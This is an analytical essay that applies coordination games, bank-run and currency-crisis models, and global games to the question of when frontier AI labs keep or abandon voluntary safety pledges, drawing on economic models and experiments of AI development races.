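# When voluntary AI safety commitments hold and when they unravel

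## Safety pledges, coordination games and bank runs

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by an AI company to follow a safety practice that no law requires. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have made many pledges since 2023: to the White House in July of that year, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, in their own safety policies, and at the White House again in September 2026.

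No court enforces a lab's safety pledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, ranks the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample. The labs write the commitments, choose the criteria, judge their own results and revise the text when they like. A lab keeps its word mostly out of self-interest, which depends in part on what its rivals do. A lab that delays a product for testing loses less if its competitors delay theirs, so the labs have to guess what one another will do. In principle, a pledge can therefore last for years or collapse within weeks with no change in the technology or its risks. Economists have studied the same pattern in bank runs and currency crises.

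### What pledges ask for

Pledges differ a good deal in what they require, and the least demanding require a lab to publish something. At the Seoul summit, for example, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists the signatories.

Other pledges concern testing and audit. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Each company is to set up internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor to assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

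A lab can also promise resources for safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people.

Slowing, or pacing, means holding back gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in an essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). This is the closest several labs have come to pledging to slow down at the same time, but a company commits to less by agreeing that the industry should slow down than by promising to slow its own work.

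A pledge to pause training goes further than other safety pledges. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

Publishing a framework takes some staff time and risks some embarrassment, while a lab that pauses may lose its lead. Whatever the pledge, a lab can later keep it or abandon it, whether by dropping it openly, diluting it or quietly breaking it.

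### Two games that look alike

Suppose two labs, A and B, have made the same pledge, and each must decide whether to keep it without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good the result is for each lab overall, including revenue, reputation, and its share of the harm from any accident. Lab A's number comes first.

| Stag hunt | B keeps | B abandons |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
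| **A abandons** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together can bring down a stag, but each can also go off alone and be sure of catching a hare. Similarly, a lab that abandons the pledge gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other lab does. A lab that keeps the pledge gets 4 if the other lab also keeps it and 0 if the other lab abandons it.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single player gains by changing its own. The stag hunt has two in which each lab makes a definite choice. If both labs keep their pledges, a lab that switched alone would see its payoff fall from 4 to 3. If both abandon them, a lab that switched alone would see its payoff fall from 3 to 0. A game like this, in which "all keep" and "all abandon" are both equilibria, is a coordination game. Both labs prefer "all keep", but they can still end up in "all abandon".

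If A thinks B will keep the pledge with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 4*p* to A on average and abandoning it is worth 3, so keeping is the better choice only if *p* is above three quarters. A lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or abandon the pledge should therefore abandon it, even though it would much prefer that both keep it. Evidence about B's intentions that raises A's estimate of *p* from 60 to 90 per cent changes A's best choice, even if the pledge and its payoffs stay the same.

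If a lab could take its rival's customers by abandoning the pledge while the rival keeps it, its payoff in that case would be 5 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps | B abandons |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A abandons** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Assurances can't rescue a pledge from a prisoner's dilemma, so somebody has to change the payoffs. If lab A is certain that lab B will keep the pledge, A gets 5 by abandoning it and 4 by keeping it. If A is certain that B will abandon it, A gets 3 by abandoning it and 0 by keeping it. Abandoning is better either way, so the only equilibrium is for both labs to abandon the pledge, although each would get 4 if both kept it. Each lab also has a motive to give false assurances, because a lab that means to abandon the pledge gains 2 if it persuades its rival to keep it. In the stag hunt it would gain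 nothing by this, since abandoning is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and that is one reason to take friendly statements more seriously there.

The two games are easy to confuse because both have what economists call strategic complementarity, meaning that a player's gain from an action rises as more of the others take it. In the stag hunt, keeping the pledge yields 1 more than abandoning it if the rival keeps, and 3 less if the rival abandons. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping yields 1 less if the rival keeps and 3 less if the rival abandons. Keeping is therefore more attractive in both games when the rival keeps, but only in the stag hunt does it become the better choice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes the common observation that when one AI lab weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. That may well be true, and it is evidence of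 complementarity, but it doesn't settle which of the two games the labs are playing.

### A run on a sound bank

With many players, the stag hunt becomes a bank run. The standard model comes from Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983, reprinted in 2000). Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) explains it with small numbers.

One hundred people deposit 1 each in a bank. The bank invests the 100 in projects that double in value if held for two periods but return only the original stake if cashed in after one. Such assets are called illiquid because they are worth much less now than if the owner waits. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but at the start nobody knows which ones. The bank offers everyone a kind of insurance against this risk by paying 1.28 for withdrawing early or 1.813 for waiting, whereas someone who owned a project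 directly would get 1 or 2. People who dislike risk prefer the bank's terms, so they deposit.

If only the 25 depositors who need money withdraw early, the bank cashes in 32 units of its assets to pay them (25 × 1.28). The remaining 68 units double to 136, which gives each of the other 75 depositors 1.813, as promised. A depositor with no urgent need gets more by waiting for 1.813 than by withdrawing 1.28 early, so when everyone expects only those 25 to withdraw early, only they do.

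Suppose instead that the same depositor expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank can raise at most 100 by cashing in every project, and 79 payments of 1.28 come to 101.12. The money will run out before the bank can pay its 79th customer in full, and anyone who waits will get nothing, so the depositor joins the queue. The others reason the same way, and the run they expected happens.

Under Diamond's formula, if a fraction *f* of depositors withdraws early, each person who waits receives 2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*), provided the bank has anything left.

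| Share withdrawing early | Assets the bank must cash in | Paid to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | 1.81 |
| 40% | 51.2 | 1.63 |
| 56.25% | 72 | 1.28 |
| 60% | 76.8 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 89.6 | 0.69 |
| 79% or more | all 100 | 0 |

A depositor does better by waiting than by withdrawing unless they expect more than 56.25 per cent of the other depositors to withdraw.

In this example, the bank pays out 168 in total when people wait (32 early and 136 late), but only 100 in a run. This loss occurs even though the bank has made no bad loans and the depositors are not panicking irrationally.

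Small doubts do not start a run. Diamond points out that a depositor who expects 27 per cent to withdraw will still wait, and one who expects 97 per cent to withdraw will still run. A run starts only when depositors' expectations change greatly at the same time, which requires nearly all of them to see the same thing and believe that the others have seen it too. A newspaper story about the bank's troubles can start a run even if many readers know it is wrong, because they may expect other readers to act on it. Governments introduced deposit insurance to prevent runs of this kind.

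### Currency pegs

A currency peg resembles a safety pledge more closely in one respect, because it is a public promise. A government commits to exchanging its currency at a fixed rate, and can break that commitment if it accepts the consequences. Economists had long blamed the collapse of pegs on bad policy that made it inevitable. Obstfeld (1984), in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, modelled a peg that could last indefinitely but can still collapse. If speculators expect the central bank to turn to inflation once the peg breaks, anyone who holds the currency during a run faces a certain loss, so everyone sells, the reserves run out and the inflation follows. If they expect no change of policy, the run cannot start, because the currency would rise after the break and the sellers would lose. Obstfeld noted this dependence on expected policy as a difference from the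 Diamond–Dybvig bank.

Not every peg is open to this kind of attack. In *Currency Crisis Models*, Danielsson (2013) presents a version in which the government compares the cost of defending the peg with a fixed cost *Q* of breaking it. The cost of defence depends on the gap *g* between the pegged rate and the rate the government would otherwise choose, and on trust, because markets that expect a devaluation demand higher interest rates. With simple weights, defence costs *g*² when markets trust the peg and (2*g*)² when they do not. If *Q* is 9 and the gap is 1, defence costs 1 or 4, so the government defends the peg whether or not markets trust it. If the gap is 4, defence costs 16 or 64, and the government gives up the peg in either case. If the gap is 2, defence costs 4 with trust and 16 without it, so the peg survives only if markets trust it.

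So expectations decide whether promises of middling strength hold. On 16 September 1992 the Bank of England raised interest rates from 10 to 12 per cent and announced a further rise to 15. This failed to stop the selling of pounds, and sterling left the European exchange rate mechanism that evening. Britain was in recession, with unemployment above 10 per cent, and high interest rates were hurting the economy. Obstfeld's *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995) describes this kind of vulnerability, in which high unemployment makes defending the currency painful and speculators know it. Danielsson adds that most attacks come after a country's economic position has worsened, which is a reason not to blame every broken promise on panic.

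Models with two equilibria also do not explain what makes expectations shift from one to the other, as Pesenti and Tille (2000) observe in *The Economics of Currency Crises and Contagion*. Part of the answer came from global games, a later class of models in which slight differences in what each player knows can leave only one equilibrium.

### From depositors to labs

The papers on bank runs and currency pegs were not written about AI labs, so applying them to AI pledges is an analogy. Its parts correspond as follows.

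| | Bank run | Currency peg | Safety pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Depositors | Speculators | Labs |
| The damaging choice | Withdrawing | Selling the currency | Abandoning the pledge |
| What may collapse | The bank | The fixed rate | The pledge |
| What protects it | The bank's soundness | Reserves and a healthy economy | The strength of the pledge |

*Dynamic Speculative Attacks* (Chamley, 2002) calls a fixed exchange rate "an open invitation to a stag hunt". The comparison with labs can mislead because the hunters there are speculators, who succeed together by breaking the promise to maintain the rate, whereas labs succeed together by keeping theirs. The coordination logic is otherwise the same.

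The strength of a pledge, written θ, is the share of labs that must abandon it before it collapses. In Diamond's bank the corresponding figure is about 78 per cent, the share of depositors whose withdrawals exhaust the assets. If ten labs have signed a pledge and θ is 0.4, the pledge survives three departures and collapses at the fourth. θ should depend on the type of pledge. A published safety framework remains useful to readers after a rival stops publishing, but a speed limit is more fragile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a theoretical model of competing labs, finds that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab, which suggests a θ close to zero. No balance sheet records θ, so labs have to estimate it from what they can see of one another.

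The bank-run analogy is loose in two places. First, there are few labs. If a 26th depositor leaves Diamond's bank, the payment to each person who waits drops from 1.813 to about 1.803, which is too little to matter. Six companies signed the accord of September 2026, so one departure would remove a sixth of the signatories, and possibly the one whose participation persuaded the others. Second, because they are few, labs can watch each other and respond, whereas Diamond's depositors all choose at once. Chamley makes a similar criticism of one-shot models of currency attacks, since real speculators observe each other closely and react fast.

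The looser fit, and I think any reader of the two tables will see why it matters more, is that labs are rivals.

Unlike bank depositors, AI labs compete with one another. A depositor who withdraws early gets 1.28 and gains nothing from the others' patience, much as the hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A lab that abandons a pledge, however, may profit because its competitors keep theirs, by releasing first and taking their customers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where labs compete for a prize and share the danger of a catastrophe, racing leads to catastrophe with a probability of 75.0 per cent in the baseline case, against 4.1 per cent when all labs adopt the single pace that is best for them jointly. Removing the contest for the prize, before changing anything else, closes more than nine tenths of that gap. The percentages depend on the model's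 assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how much rivalry alone can add to the risk. If the prize for getting ahead of a lab that keeps its pledge is large enough, the payoff for defecting rises from the 3 of the stag hunt to the 5 of the prisoner's dilemma, and assuring labs that the others will comply will no longer hold the pledge together.

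## Finding out whether the labs face a coordination game

A lab's expectations about its rivals affect whether it keeps a pledge only in a coordination game, where each lab wants to keep the pledge if it expects the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab has an incentive to break the pledge even if it is sure its rivals will keep theirs, and a lab that would keep the pledge even if no other lab did doesn't need reassurance. Anyone who designs or judges a pledge should therefore first work out which game the labs are playing. The answer can differ between pledges, and labs that signed the same pledge may have different incentives.

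### Two tests

The equilibrium test is whether a lab would keep the pledge if it were sure all the others would. The response test is whether a rival's restraint raises or lowers the lab's gain from restraint, which is its payoff from keeping the pledge minus its payoff from abandoning it. In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a rival's restraint raises this gain, but the gain becomes positive only in the stag hunt.

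In the game of chicken, a rival's restraint lowers a lab's gain from keeping the pledge. The name comes from drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve, just as each lab hopes that the other will be careful. Suppose that if both labs raced, they would almost certainly cause a disaster that left both with 0, and that a lab keeping the pledge alone would get 1. If each lab still gets 4 when both keep the pledge, and a lab that abandons it alone still gets 5, the gain from keeping it is −1 when the rival keeps it and 1 when the rival abandons it.

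| | A rival's restraint raises the lab's gain from restraint | A rival's restraint lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab would keep the pledge if all others did** | Coordination game, unless the lab would keep the pledge even alone | The lab keeps the pledge whatever the others do |
| **The lab would not** | The lab abandons the pledge whatever the others do | The lab abandons the pledge if the others keep it, and may keep it if they don't |

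Publicity about rivals' good conduct supports a pledge in a coordination game but undermines it in a game of chicken, where a lab that learns its rivals are holding back has more reason to race.

Different pledges probably correspond to different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing language models, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and brinkmanship as chicken. These labels come from general reasoning, not measurement, but they fit the fact that slowing down is a much bigger sacrifice for a lab than publishing a framework.

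### Why a rival's pause may tempt a lab to race

The main objection to treating safety pledges as coordination games is that they may fail the response test. Suppose three labs are level and two promise to stop for a year. Before the promise, the third lab could gain only a small edge by working faster, since the others would try to match it. Now it can gain a year's lead if it keeps working. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when a player's gain from an action falls as more of the others take it, and restraint may be such an action.

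A starker view is that racing is the better choice whatever rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, partly because racing makes rivals more likely to race too. Dasdan (2025) defends it in *The Tragedy of Productivity* and counts AI development among the hardest coordination problems on record.

Whether rivals are tempted to speed up when one lab pauses depends on what they stand to win and lose. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, all the labs compete for one prize, and each also has a stake that it keeps unless there is a catastrophe. When one lab holds back, each rival's odds of winning improve. The contest becomes closer for that rival, so an extra month's lead adds more to its odds. But its expected payoff is also larger, so any further gain is proportionally smaller and speeding up puts more at risk.

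When all the labs are moving at the same speed and one slows a little, its rivals will slow down too only if the prize divided by the stake is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times the stake, and with six, more than 24 times. The paper's main example has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so the rivals don't respond to a small slowdown, but they slow somewhat in response to a larger one.

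A joint pledge to slow down is not an equilibrium in this model. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it cuts accumulated danger by at least 8.3 points on the model's scale, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points. At the pace that is best for the labs jointly, another month cuts the danger by only 0.25 points, so every lab would want to speed up again. But each lab in the model chooses one research effort for the whole race, so none can react if another cheats.

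One reply to the objection is that a lab gains nothing by winning a race to disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about states. They think a race would increase the danger of great-power war and loss of control so much that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also considers a disaster that harms everyone, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a catastrophe that hits everyone equally cancels out when each side compares moving first with moving second, so the fear of coming second determines what each side does.

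The disagreement depends on how much one lab's restraint reduces the danger. If the rival will go ahead anyway and cause the same disaster, a lab gains no safety by waiting, and the risk does cancel out. If the rival would also wait, both are safer. Shared risk can therefore create a stag hunt when the danger comes from whichever lab is most advanced, because a pause then works only if nobody overtakes the lab that pauses. Shared risk does less to create a stag hunt when each lab adds its own separate danger, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In that case, a lab that pauses alone still removes its own contribution to the danger, however fast the others move, and shared risk gives it no extra reason to match its rivals' restraint.

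The other reply is that labs interact repeatedly. If a lab speeds up now, its rivals may race later, so it has to weigh the immediate gain against the loss of their restraint. Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet the usual requirements for this to work, which are that the players are patient, the game has no end, and everyone can see what the others do. The need for an endless game may be the most serious problem, because the threat of a later race would not deter a lab that could win so decisively that nobody could respond.

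### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines shared risk and the ability to react in one model to study when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. It appeared in September, soon after Amodei's call for pacing.

Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and each can see what the other has built. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes if it has not struck already. The hazard never falls as the leader moves further above the threshold. A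 disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival races. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β when they both race.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level advance together along the safety threshold. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may move a little further ahead, then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, a single number summarising the danger of racing from the threshold onwards.

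| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | In an example with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the growth each firm gives up when both pace. Their profits then grow at *g*(α − β) instead of α − β, so the cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, a firm does better by racing even when it is sure its rival will pace, so mutual pacing is not an equilibrium.

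The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. The rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not the firm slows down, so slowing down gives up only the growth from the firm's own progress, (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard is greater than that, a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even though its rival won't.

Between the cutoffs, the firms face a coordination game in which each does best by pacing if its rival paces and racing if its rival races. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so expectations matter over a wider range of hazards when a rival's progress does more damage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows that rivalry can destroy a coordination game, but here there would be no coordination game without rivalry.

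Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in this middle range, using an effective hazard of 0.9 and the values in the table. At their discount rate, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40 per unit of their starting profits if both pace forever, and 0.345 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing alone reduces its earnings by about 1.5 per cent, which is enough to keep both firms racing even though both would earn more by pacing.

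Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces what a lab gives up by pacing, and this second effect is at least as strong. Patience helps because the danger is greatest late in a race, so it makes no difference if the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Even very fast safety progress does not guarantee restraint, because when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* is to 1.

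The model also gives a more exact answer to the argument from repeated play. Suppose both firms pace and threaten to race forever if either departs from the agreed path. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat is credible, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. As before, the threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when joint pacing leaves the firms better off than joint racing. Firms that think the risk is below the lower cutoff can't use threats to sustain permanent pacing.

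Pacing may also come too late. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing pattern, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firm exposed to danger throughout. Hidden capabilities also make pacing harder to sustain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits that keep growing, so pledges hold more easily than they would in a contest for a single prize. But the firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Executives who also care about harm to everyone else would be more willing to pace their development.

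*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rival is rational. The outcome depends on a firm's trust in its rival as well as on the risk. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

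### What people do in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled an AI race long before the current pledges. In their model, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, teams give up safety for speed, and the winner's level of safety alone determines the chance of disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by "enmity", a measure of how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Telling the teams more about their positions can raise the overall risk.

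*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who copy whichever strategy earns more. In a short race for a large prize, with unsafe development 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback from unsafe work. If that risk is below 0.33, everyone does better by taking it. Above 0.78, safe behaviour spreads. Between those values, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off developing safely.

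This middle zone contains two different games. If a developer's rival stays safe, the developer gets half the prize by also staying safe. By cutting corners it gets the whole prize, 1.5 times as fast, provided it avoids a setback. Staying safe is therefore better only if 0.5 exceeds 1.5 × (1 − risk), which requires a risk above two thirds. Below two thirds, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between two thirds and 0.78, they are in a coordination game, but the simulated population still settles on the worse equilibrium.

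*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people played a similar game. The study recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and its main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant ran a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

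The winner, but not the loser, could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

If players could only choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, their expected earnings would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Equilibria |
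|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Both safe; both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Both safe; both unsafe |

Unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 0.515. Safe and unsafe play are both equilibria from there up to about 0.921, and above that only safe play is. These are the same three regions as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, although the rules of the game are quite different.

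The middle region is fragile, however. When Fernández Domingos and Han also allowed strategies that copy the opponent's last move, playing safe in every round was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A player can choose Unsafe once, play safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and yields an average payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. An equilibrium test of a real pledge should therefore consider the smallest breach that would benefit a lab, as well as open abandonment.

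Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90 per cent risk than at 60, but players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels. At 10 per cent risk, a condition the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

Given the payoffs in the table, a player facing a 60 per cent risk should play safe only if they are at least 68 per cent confident that their opponent will too. At 90 per cent risk, 3 per cent confidence is enough. This large change in incentives made no visible difference to how people played. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

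The opponent's last move mattered much more. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same roughly doubled. That is what one would expect if people reciprocate restraint, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed.

The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, and the player ahead was less likely to. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, since those ahead were more inclined to choose it again. A lab that is behind may well be the most likely to break a pledge, but this experiment provides only weak evidence for that.

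The experiment also leaves out shared risk, the feature most likely to make safety pledges coordination games. Each player's risk was private, so a player could escape it by losing. If an AI disaster would harm every lab, coming second would not protect a lab from it.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compares 420 runs of the same game by seven language models with 340 runs from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

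The researchers sorted the runs into eleven typical patterns of play. People showed all eleven, whereas most models showed only a few. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do.

These results are a reason not to forecast labs' behaviour by having language models play their executives. The forecast would depend heavily on the choice of model, and a model may choose moves without following the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

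### Placing a real pledge

An assessor can collect only indirect evidence about α, β and the hazard. The labs' own estimates of these matter more here than the true values, because a lab acts on what its leaders believe.

| What to find out | Where to look | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| What a lab gains by breaking the pledge alone | How many customers moved after earlier releases, and how many moved back | Large and lasting gains point to "only racing" |
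| What a lab loses by keeping it alone | Cash reserves, debts, and revenue that depends on the next model | Heavy losses mean that a lab will race if it expects others to |
| Whether delay makes anyone safer | What safety teams achieved during past delays | Quick progress favours pacing |
| How dangerous the lab's leaders think racing is | Internal risk reports, board papers and spending on safeguards | Higher estimates favour pacing |
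| How rivals react to restraint | Rivals' release dates and computing budgets after one lab held back | If they sped up, the pledge fails the response test |

The assessor should look closely at past delays, including whether safety research progressed during them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if safety research makes no progress over time, slowing down only prolongs the labs' exposure to danger, and even a rule binding all of them would not make them slow down. Conduct that costs a lab money is better evidence than its public statements, since a lab in a prisoner's dilemma gains by giving false assurances. The assessor should assess each lab separately, because leaders and followers face different temptations, and include any developer outside the pledge that could reach the frontier.

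The estimate of risk is likely to cause the most disagreement, and it can move a pledge from one region to another. Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises a lab's profits at a rate of 40 per cent a year, that a rival's racing lowers them at 30 per cent a year, and that safety research advances at half the speed of unrestrained development. If the hazard is constant above the safety threshold, the cutoffs under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas are 5 and 20 per cent a year. Labs that put the hazard at 3 per cent will race. At 10 per cent they are in a coordination game, and at 30 per cent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If safety research speeds up to four fifths of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 8 per cent. Labs at 3 per cent are then in a coordination game, and for those at 10 per cent pacing is the only equilibrium.

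Published assumptions about the danger differ by more than this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses two probabilities of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development, 75 per cent and 25 per cent. These correspond to average hazards of about 92 and 19 per cent a year, which fall on either side of the upper cutoff in the first version of the example.

Labs may also disagree about the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms face the same known hazard, but the reasoning behind their cutoffs still applies if the firms hold different beliefs. With cutoffs of 5 and 20 per cent, a lab that puts the hazard at 3 per cent would race even if it were sure that its rival would pace. A rival that puts it at 10 per cent would have kept the pledge with a like-minded partner, but it does better to race if the other lab is racing, so the pledge fails. The most important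 estimate is therefore the lowest one held by any lab that could take the lead, not the average. Convincing evidence of danger or faster safety research could change the sceptical lab's choice, but promises from the worried lab won't.

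## Calculating the tipping point of a pledge

A coordination game has two equilibria, so an assessor who knows that labs are in such a game still can't tell which equilibrium they will reach. Economists had the same problem with bank runs. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a run follows a shift in expectations that "could depend on almost anything", so nobody can work out how likely it is. Global games remove much of this vagueness by dropping the assumption that all depositors know exactly how sound the bank is and know that the others know it too. If each depositor sees the bank's condition with a small private error, a short calculation can often find the point at which the outcome flips.

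Economists developed these models to study investors, speculators and depositors. Applying them to safety pledges extends that work, and the lab payoffs in the examples below are invented.

### How small errors remove an equilibrium

The theory began when van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied games with two players and two choices in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. Their example is about investment, but it works equally well for two labs with a pledge. A lab that abandons the pledge gets 0. A lab that keeps it gets *v* if the other lab keeps it too, and *v* − 1 if the other abandons it.

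If both labs know *v* exactly, then whatever the other does, each keeps the pledge when *v* is above 1 and abandons it when *v* is below 0. When *v* is between 0 and 1, "both keep" and "both abandon" are both equilibria.

Now suppose each lab estimates *v* with a small error and cannot see the other's estimate. A lab whose estimate is below 0 abandons the pledge. If a lab's estimate is just above 0, its rival's is about as likely to be lower as higher, and the rival will abandon if it is lower. Keeping the pledge is therefore worth at most about 0 minus a half, so this lab abandons too. A lab with a slightly higher estimate can work that out and abandons as well. The reasoning extends upward from the region below 0, where abandoning is the only sensible choice, and downward from the region above 1, where keeping the pledge is the only sensible choice.

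Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of the theory, give an equation for each step. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, it produces these numbers:

| Step | Labs abandon if their estimate is below | Labs keep if their estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two boundaries meet at 0.5, so each lab has only one course of action at any estimate other than 0.5. Smaller errors make the steps shorter, but the boundaries still meet at 0.5. This result holds even if the extreme cases at either end are very unlikely, as long as the labs can't rule them out.

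The boundary is at 0.5 because a lab whose estimate lies exactly on it thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or abandon the pledge. In two-player games, the equilibrium that survives is the one that does better against such a rival, which game theorists call risk-dominant. In the earlier stag hunt, "both abandon" is risk-dominant because a lab should keep the pledge only if its rival is more than 75 per cent likely to do so. Carlsson and van Damme proved that as the errors shrink towards zero, players in any game with two players and two actions must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

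Some worthwhile pledges fail as a result. Whenever *v* is above 0, two labs are better off if both keep the pledge than if both abandon it, but they still abandon it when *v* is between 0 and 0.5.

The labs could try to solve this by sharing their estimates. As with the assurances discussed earlier, this works only if a lab that means to abandon the pledge gains nothing from its rival's restraint. In that case, Morris and Shin explain, honest talk can get both labs to keep every worthwhile pledge. But a lab that races probably does benefit when its rivals hold back, because it faces weaker competition or less shared danger. Private assurances would therefore probably help labs less than they would help two hunters.

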